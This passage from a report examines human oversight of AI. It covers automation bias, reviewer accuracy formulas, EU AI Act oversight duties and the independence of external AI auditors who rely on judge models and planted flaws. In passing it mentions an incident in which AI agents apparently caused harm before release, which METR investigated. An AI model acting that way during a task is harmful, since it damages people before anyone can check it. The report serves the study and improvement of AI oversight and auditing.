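Evidence from other fields suggests that the problem is not limited to hurried students. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people miss errors, and that when they do override an algorithm, they often make the decision less accurate or more biased. He would put the burden on institutions by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

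The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on human oversight of biased AI advice, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did timed sums and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers trained "generic" models to predict these results from personal details including gender and nationality, and "fair" models that ignored those two. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

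Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with grades from one of the models. The researchers told them which kind of model they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, but neither influenced them much. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The models still affected how the professionals treated women, whom they slightly favoured when they had no model. The fair model removed that preference but not their bias by nationality,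 while the generic model led them to discriminate against women. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination.

The students seem to have trusted the software too much and the professionals too little, since the students submitted almost every draft and the professionals ignored most of the advice. An organisation would not help much by simply raising or lowering that trust, because people need to tell the software's good outputs from its bad ones.

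### When a reviewer makes a verdict worse

A simple formula shows how demanding this is. Suppose a judge model gives yes-or-no verdicts and a person may reverse them. Let *a* be the share of verdicts the model gets right, *s* the share of right verdicts that the person leaves alone, and *c* the share of wrong verdicts that the person corrects. Then

accuracy after review = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

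If the model is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but also reverses 10% of its correct verdicts, accuracy falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. To improve on the model, this reviewer would have to reverse fewer than 5.6% of its correct verdicts. If the model were right 99% of the time, the limit would be about 0.5%.

This may explain much of the largest body of evidence on the subject. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could average results across different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or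 AI alone. They had found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI.

The second comparison is slightly unfair to combinations, because picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever was raised by chance. It also covers less than a tenth of the results. The average hides a lot of variation, so it can't predict how a particular audit team will do. The meta-analysis is more useful for identifying what accompanied better results. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is encouraging for workflows like Park's. However, this division of work was not assigned at random, and tasks that divide easily may simply suit teamwork.

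AI agents also did almost all the work on the meta-analysis. They screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers, while the three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Even if a sample of 30 contained no errors, the overall error rate could still be as high as 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues rightly describe the sampling as a sanity check and call for larger independent audits.

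### A counterexample from breast screening

People and AI can work together well under the right conditions. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in *The Lancet*, with about 106,000 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although chance could explain that difference. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

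Radiologists are susceptible to automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. This is compatible with the result of the trial, which measured the overall effect across all cases. A bias towards accepting advice does harm only when the advice is wrong, and a good screening program is seldom wrong.

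The trial does not contradict the meta-analysis either. It shows that radiologists using AI can do better than two radiologists without it. Because no group had AI read the mammograms alone, the trial cannot show whether a radiologist improves on the AI.

Several features of screening made success more likely. The software determined how much human attention each image got, but radiologists still decided whom to call back. Radiologists also do the same task every day and eventually learn from a biopsy or a later diagnosis whether they were right. Most chatbot auditors never get this feedback. For example, an auditor who dismisses a flag on a chatbot's advice about a supplement may never hear whether a customer followed the advice and fell ill, so neither the auditor nor the organisation can learn which verdicts to distrust.

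### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-supported remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's verdict, and Green cites evidence that this can help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs that force people to think first, for example by making them decide before the AI's suggestion appears, reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Participants liked these designs less, and auditors with many cases to review might too.

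An organisation can limit and measure the influence of an AI judge's verdicts on auditors by hiding them for a random part of the queue. If an auditor calls 20% of transcripts failures when the verdict is hidden and 45% when it is visible, the verdict is influencing the auditor. The blind judgements can also serve as the independent human labels needed to correct the judge's scores.

Planting known errors measures reviewers' alertness and may also raise it. Airport security uses software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Failures are also rare for reviewers of a safe chatbot, so planting some could help them miss fewer. This is untested on long transcripts. An organisation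 has to remove the planted cases before it calculates a failure rate, and it needs enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 has an estimated catch rate of 80%, give or take 11 percentage points.

Organisations should also re-check a sample of the cases on which person and machine agreed. The auditors and the Detector recorded different categories on only 11 flagged probes, so any mistakes they shared would be among the other 264. Reviewers may be tempted to check only the disagreements, because there are fewer of them and Park's display for practitioners draws attention to them by showing both judgements. If a second person re-judged a random 60 of the 264 without seeing either verdict and found no mistakes, the share of wrong categories among the 264 would probably be below 5%. The case for re-checking is statistical, since there seem to be no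 experiments on whether it changes how carefully the first reviewer works.

The evidence on workload comes mainly from cases where oversight failed. According to the EDPS, Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had too many clients, little training and no clear rules on when to do so. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated demands for welfare repayments, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices sent, and many staff passed them on without reading them.

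More time may not be enough if people spend it badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or about learning where the system was weak and looking there. An audit team could assign work the same way, as long as somebody still reads a random sample of the rest. Nobody has established how many transcripts a person can review in a day before the quality drops, but a team could find out by planting errors for reviewers to catch.

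People who oversee an algorithm need the authority to overrule it, but that authority can do harm by itself. In the Polish job centres, some managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the algorithm's results, which made the advisers' oversight meaningless. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were completely free to overrule the fair model, and they used that freedom partly to favour the applicants they already preferred. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and participants asked for guidance on when to override. An auditor therefore needs both permission and written grounds for rejecting an AI judge's verdict, and somebody should check whether the rejections follow a pattern.

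Training and explanations are popular alternatives, but the evidence for them is weaker. Green reports that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In the meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output. But the EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also gives cases where oversight succeeded, such as child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. An explanation probably helps when the person can check it against something, such as a product listing, and does little when it only sounds plausible.

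The mixed results support Walter's (2023) proposal, in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, that organisations should test human oversight as they would test the AI. If tests show that the oversight fails to prevent harm or makes matters worse, organisations should not rely on it. This rule is stricter than the one most organisations follow, since few know how many errors their reviewers catch.

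### When sharing the work strengthens judgement

Agents help most reliably when they give people more to think about. Each student tried a wider range of attacks when an agent suggested some, and radiologists used risk scores to decide where to look more closely. Some students also started to copy the agent's style, but an organisation can reduce this risk by letting auditors write their first few attacks unaided.

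Help from an AI agent can weaken human judgement in a shared audit when it arrives as a finished verdict or text. The person then has to find a reason to object, usually in less time than it would take to judge the case afresh. The record looks the same whether or not they thought about it, so a company that reads "confirmed by a human auditor" on 150 reports cannot tell which ones anyone considered.

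The danger does not always justify having people review every decision. If a judge model is right 99% of the time on some question, most reviewers would make its verdicts less accurate, so an organisation would do better to let the verdicts stand and have people check a random sample. It should then describe the audit as automated with human spot checks, which is more honest than claiming that people reviewed every result.

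For questions on which the model is weaker, Park's workflow would need only small changes. The auditor could record a verdict and a one-sentence reason before the Detector's flag appears. If the verdict and the flag agree, the drafting agent could build the report around the auditor's sentence, which would keep the human reasoning in the record. If they disagree, the auditor would have to reread the reply. This would add perhaps half a minute to each probe, and the Detector could still catch problems the auditor missed.

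No experiment has yet compared that arrangement with the original one. A fair test would give some auditors only the suggested attacks, some the suggestions and an immediate verdict, and some the suggestions and a delayed verdict. Independent experts would decide which replies were failures. The test should also run for months rather than 12 minutes, because Bainbridge worried about what happens to people's skills when they stop doing the ordinary work. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their hundreds of experiments do not settle that question either.

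## Who answers for the result: responsibility, EU law and independent auditors

Even if judge models became more accurate than any human reviewer, someone would still have to answer for what happened after an audit. The argument for keeping people on those grounds has four steps:

1. When an AI system harms somebody, a person or an organisation must be answerable for releasing it.
2. To be answerable, they must understand what they decided and have had the power to decide otherwise.
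3. Nobody can hold a machine to account.
4. A person or an organisation must therefore evaluate the audit's results and decide what to do about them.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another. The second party can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may face consequences.

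### Does each step hold?

The first step holds for explanation and correction, but not necessarily for payment. A critic could object that victims mostly need money, which doesn't have to come from whoever was at fault. New Zealand has paid for most accidental injuries from a public scheme since 1974, and a similar fund could compensate a patient harmed by a chatbot's wrong dosage advice. But the patient would not learn why it happened, and the company would have less reason to fix the chatbot.

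The second step needs a similar qualification. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It does not require victims to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, so a company could owe damages for a flaw that none of its staff understood. But explaining a decision requires understanding it, and it seems unfair to blame someone who could not have acted differently.

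Better technology challenges the third step most. A judge model can already give reasons for a verdict, and its developer can retrain it after a mistake. But the reasons may not match what produced the verdict, and the model has no assets to pay a victim. Legislation could make payment possible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which could be liable for damage. Such a person could pay if it had compulsory insurance. But a company could then design the entity that takes the blame for its product, and UNESCO's principles rule out legal personality for AI. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the EU's AI Act, gives three arguments for human oversight, one of which is that assigning oversight to people provides accountability where AI systems lack legal liability. The third step is true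 today, but partly because of how lawmakers have assigned liability.

The premises show that somebody must be able to justify relying on the audit, but it does not follow that this person must have read the transcripts.

### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can also satisfy the argument on paper by appointing someone who has no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the result in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

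A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits her description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. US safety investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator behind the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but the investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually worked.

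An auditor can end up in the same position without a crash. Suppose an auditor has to approve a judge model's verdicts on 400 transcripts a day. Reading one properly takes ten minutes, so the auditor can read 48 in an eight-hour day. The other 352 approvals are a formality, but they carry the auditor's name. If one of those transcripts shows a failure that later injures a customer, the auditor will be the one on record, instead of the manager who set the quota.

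Legal duties could make this worse. The EU requires developers of high-risk AI to give users instructions, including on oversight. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, notes that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed those instructions. That is reasonable if the instructions were feasible. But if they required ten minutes per transcript and the employer allowed 72 seconds, the overseer's failure to follow them does little to show who was responsible.

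### Tracing a failure to the people who had control

Theories of meaningful human control offer a reply to Elish. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
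- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. The gate on the Singapore coffee brand's ordering agent failed the tracking condition because the company cared about faulty orders but the gate let them all through. A better rule for the gate would have fixed this, but a human signature on each result would not.

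The tracing condition can also move responsibility away from the person at the end of the process. In the example with 400 transcripts, the manager knew the quota and could have changed it, so the manager is more plausibly to blame than the auditor. This answers much of Elish's complaint, provided that whoever investigates the failure traces it back to the quota.

Tracing requires only one suitable person, but a large company may spread the relevant knowledge over several. For example, an engineer may know how often the judge model errs and a manager may know how little time the reviewers have, while the executive who approves the release knows neither. A company can avoid this by deciding before an audit who approves the rubric, who accepts the judge's error rate and who decides on release, and by making sure the person who decides on release is told what the others know.

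### Reading the outputs or relying on a tested tool

Hospital laboratories show how people can answer for results they did not check one by one. Staff regularly run control samples with known values through the blood analyser and stop using it when its results drift. If a patient receives a wrong result, the laboratory still has to explain it, and can do so by showing how and when it last tested the analyser.

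An auditor could rely on a judge model in the same way if they measured its errors on comparable transcripts, repeated the measurement whenever the judge or the target system changed, and remained free to stop using it. Someone would still have to read a sample of the transcripts, but not all of them.

The comparison is weak because a blood sample contains a definite amount of glucose, whereas two careful people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was irresponsible. The person who decides to rely on the judge for such questions also endorses the values in its rubric and should be able to defend them.

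Some people are also owed an explanation of their own case. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool learns little from hearing that the tool is right 97% of the time. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer can hardly defend its decision on an application if nobody there can say what the application contained. But an audit mostly concerns how a system behaves overall, so for most of the audit's verdicts, responsibility requires good reasons for relying on the auditing tool and doesn't require a person to read every output.

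### What overseers must be able to do under Article 14

EU law mostly takes the same position. The AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and parts of public administration. It places most duties on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Some of the measures can be part of the product, such as a warning when an application is unlike anything in the training data, and the deployer can carry out others, such as staffing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate",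 to do five things. A recruiter who uses a hiring tool should be able to:

- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its scores correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it for a particular applicant;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar.

Under the second item, the provider must enable the recruiter to stay aware of the bias, but Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to show that this awareness reduces it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers knew that a model could lead them to discriminate and still followed it as readily as they followed the fair model.

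A recital of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that overseers should have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that they do. Authority may be the hardest of the three to provide. If a manager reviews every override as an exception, a recruiter can in theory still reverse the tool's output, but will probably do so less often than the evidence warrants.

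Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose a system compares 50,000 visitors with a list of banned people, wrongly matches 0.1% of them and correctly matches the 5 visitors who are on the list. It raises about 55 alerts, of which 50 are false. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 10% of false matches leaves 5 innocent visitors under suspicion. A second reviewer who makes independent mistakes at the same rate reduces the expected number to 0.5. But if the second reviewer knows what the first decided and goes along with 80% of the wrong confirmations, 4 remain. The benefit therefore depends heavily on keeping the two verdicts separate. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more correct matches,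 19% instead of 10% if each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can do great damage, such as leading to an arrest, so the exception is hard to justify unless a second check would take too long.

### Testing before sale and monitoring afterwards

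The Act is much more open to automation in testing. Under Article 9, providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. The article does not require a person to run the tests or score the results. An auditor model could hold 10,000 conversations with a system and a judge model could score them, but the provider would still be responsible for choosing the thresholds and for the result.

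The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this assessment itself. A biometric system needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, if its provider has not fully applied the official standards or if those standards do not exist.

AI in a product that already has safety rules, such as a medical device, follows the procedure for that product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that putting high-risk AI in a product does not automatically require a notified body. A manufacturer can still rely on standards instead if the product's rules allow it.

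After a system is sold, providers must collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider about risks. The table shows how much of this work software may do.

| Task | Who is responsible | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | Provider | Write, run and score the tests |
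| Conformity assessment | Provider, or a notified body for some systems | Produce evidence, but not take responsibility for the declaration |
| Recording events during use | Provider builds the function, provider and deployer keep the logs | All of it, since the Act requires automatic logs |
| Monitoring after sale | Provider, with information from deployers | Collect and analyse data |
| Oversight during use | People whom the deployer assigns | Inform and alert them, but not replace them |
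| Acting on a remote biometric match | Deployer | Propose the match, which two people must confirm unless an exception applies |

These rules leave a gap in the oversight of auditing software. Article 14 requires a natural person to oversee the hiring tool in use. A judge model that tests the tool does not select applicants, so it probably falls outside the list of high-risk uses, and no equivalent rule requires a person to oversee it. The expert group's guidelines, by contrast, would call for more testing of a judge that people oversee less. A provider could voluntarily meet that demand by including the judge's error rates in its technical documentation.

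### When the duties begin, and the missing standards

The amendment postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Orrick, a system with a listed use that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

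The European Union gives late standards as one reason for the delay, along with slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. The amendment also has the Commission request joint standards, so that a manufacturer of, say, a medical device can satisfy the AI Act and the rules for its product together.

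*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* described two documents relevant to human oversight as still in development in April 2025: a European trustworthiness framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42105. National authorities have also begun to offer guidance. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. Such guidance can help a company plan, but unlike a harmonised standard, it does not create a presumption of conformity.

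### Checklists or experiments

The standards will have to specify how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance* compares two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has received training and been told about automation bias. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice its errors and override it when they should.

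A checklist is easy to apply, and it would catch a company that has no stop button. But an arrangement can meet every item on the list even if the overseer catches no errors. The list could also grow without end, with items for the overseer's skills, the maximum length of a shift and so on. Yet without concrete standards, according to the paper, a company could justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

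Experiments measure what the Act is meant to achieve, but they can be expensive. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new screen layout raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 150 planted errors under each layout. If it plants an error in one of every 20 cases, to keep errors fairly rare, reviewers must review 3,000 cases per layout. At three minutes per case, reviewing takes 300 hours in total. The company may also need psychologists to design the experiment, and the result may not apply to a different system or a new team.

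The paper proposes combining checklists and experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That trigger seems wrong for the most worrying cases, in which the checklist result is clear but the overseer still misses half the errors. It would be better to run a small experiment routinely and a large one when the small one gives poor results.

Article 14's division of measures between providers and deployers suggests a way to share the cost of testing human oversight. A provider could run one large experiment on its product with typical overseers and publish the results. Each deployer could then plant a few dozen errors in its own reviewers' work to check that they perform about as well as those in the provider's experiment. A small business would not have to pay for psychologists, and a regulator could ask for a specific figure. Fairness is harder to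 test this way because researchers must choose a definition of fairness before they can plant an unfair decision.

### Amodei's offer to let evaluators in

Self-assessment leaves the public dependent on what a company chooses to disclose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that although his company's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies so that outsiders could verify a slowdown.

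Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the offer as permanent. According to Krywko, evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that the proposal was "extremely naive". He argues that auditors primarily need access to people. They may also need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), internal test results and incident reports, but even a million documents can be useless if nobody explains them. He thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because any role without one goes unaudited. Serious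 audits would therefore be expensive, and there may not be enough qualified people to staff them.

Chiodo's second objection is that evaluators who work beside a company's staff and join them for drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". US regulators have long had a similar arrangement in banking, with examiners stationed inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and his 2009 report found that its staff had often deferred to the banks they supervised.

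Chiodo's two objections are hard to address together, because auditors can't question staff closely without spending time with them. Rotation is a sensible compromise. A company could host evaluators for a year at a time while a second team, which never works on site, reviews their conclusions. The second team would know less about the company, but friendships with staff wouldn't affect its judgment.

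Both critics also distrust a company's right to redact. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has already failed on safety, and Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Some redactions are clearly justified, since a report that explained how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers. The problem is that the company decides what counts as sensitive. An outside arbiter could rule on disputed passages. Evaluators could also have the right to state publicly whether the missing material would change their conclusion, since this would reveal no secrets.

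Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a broader complaint about who designs the scheme. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. A voluntary arrangement also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

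### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. In Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". An evaluator can keep a client happy without falsifying anything by leaving a sensitive topic out of the audit.

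An Anthropic policy proposal, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, would require developers of the most capable models to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator, a separate system would rate evaluators and assign them. Assignment removes the incentive to please a client in the hope of being chosen again. But an evaluator paid directly by the developer does have a financial tie, so the scheme would work better if developers paid into a common fund and the body that assigns evaluators also paid them.

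According to Lost Coast Outpost, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a statement calling for independent evaluations of AI. Binding rules are at very different stages.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Law; audits start on 1 January 2028 | A yearly outside audit of large developers |
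| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; register due by 1 January 2029 | Criteria for verification organisations and a register of auditors |
| California, November recommendations | Proposal | Compulsory independent testing and an emergency power to shut models down |
| Virginia, SB 384 | Law | A study of whether verification organisations would work |
| US Congress, Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in July 2026 | Federal licences for organisations that audit large developers |
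| EU, Digital Services Act | Law | Yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines |

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of companies that develop the most capable models. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of such a developer's revenue for that year.

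The Illinois audit is also narrow in scope. As DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains, developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they comply with the law's requirements for these frameworks. The auditor examines internal controls and recommends improvements, but the law does not explicitly require a new test of the model. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass more easily than one that fell slightly short of a stricter framework.

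The auditor must have access to all necessary materials, which meets part of Chiodo's first objection. The law does less to address his objection to redaction, because the developer may redact the report before sending it to the state, whether to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly gives any state body a right to see it. Giving regulators a confidential copy of the unredacted report would solve much of the problem without publishing anything dangerous.

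California has so far done more to regulate AI auditors than to require audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one law sets criteria for independent verification organisations and another will, from 2029, bar unregistered people from carrying out certain compliance audits. OpenAI supported both laws, but a software trade association objected that they create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards are still developing.

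In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) went much further, recommending independent testing and verification at every stage from training to deployment. Testing during training would matter because a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The recommendations are not law, but *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

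In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. An audit firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, sell it related services in the year before or after the audit, or accept a fee that depends on the result. When a chatbot is part of such a platform, the EU now looks for problems first in these audits and the platform's own risk assessments. The limits on other business and long relationships would also suit evaluators of AI models, and would be hard to reconcile with stationing the same team permanently at one company.

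### Who checks the auditing tools

These rules mainly cover who may audit and what they may see. An independent auditor with full access can still use a judge model that misses half of the failures. Auditors now usually decide for themselves how thoroughly to test their tools, much as providers assess their own hiring systems.

Clinical laboratories again offer an example to follow. Outside organisations check them by sending many laboratories identical samples, whose contents the organisations already know, and comparing the answers. A public body could do the same with audit firms by giving each firm a set of AI models, some with planted flaws and some without, and publishing how many flaws each firm found and how many false alarms it raised. AuditBench provides models with planted flaws, but nobody has run such a scheme as a condition of registering audit firms.

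The set of flawed models would have to be large. A firm that finds 6 of 10 flaws has an estimated success rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%, so the result would barely distinguish a good firm from a poor one. If the firm found 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%. The organisers would also need to replace the models regularly, because firms could tune their tools to flaws they had already seen. A high score on planted flaws would not guarantee success at finding flaws that nobody planted.

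Somebody has to check the organisers as well, but the chain of checkers ends when the evidence comes from outside the software, either from people who label transcripts independently or from injuries and complaints after release. California could use its register to require firms to disclose such evidence about their tools.

An outside audit may catch far fewer flaws than readers expect if the auditor and the developer use the same models. Suppose a developer's checks miss 20 of 100 flaws, and an outside auditor's checks also miss 20%. If the misses are unrelated, only about 4 flaws get past both. But if the auditor uses the same judge model as the developer and misses 80% of the flaws the developer missed, 16 get past both.

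Sharing a model also gives the developer some control over the audit. METR could read the Hugging Face material as quickly as it did only because OpenAI, whose agents it was investigating, raised METR's usage limit. A less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation without withholding any documents. A developer could also update the model during an audit, so that results from before and after the update no longer matched.

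An auditor can remain legally independent in these conditions and can still choose the questions, reject the model's verdicts and publish its findings. To make its evidence independent as well, it should rescore the transcripts with a model from another company or one it runs on its own computers, and have people label a sample without seeing any model's verdict. The second model may be weaker, but the auditor can measure that on the labelled sample. The contract should guarantee enough computing capacity and a fixed version of any model the developer supplies throughout the audit.
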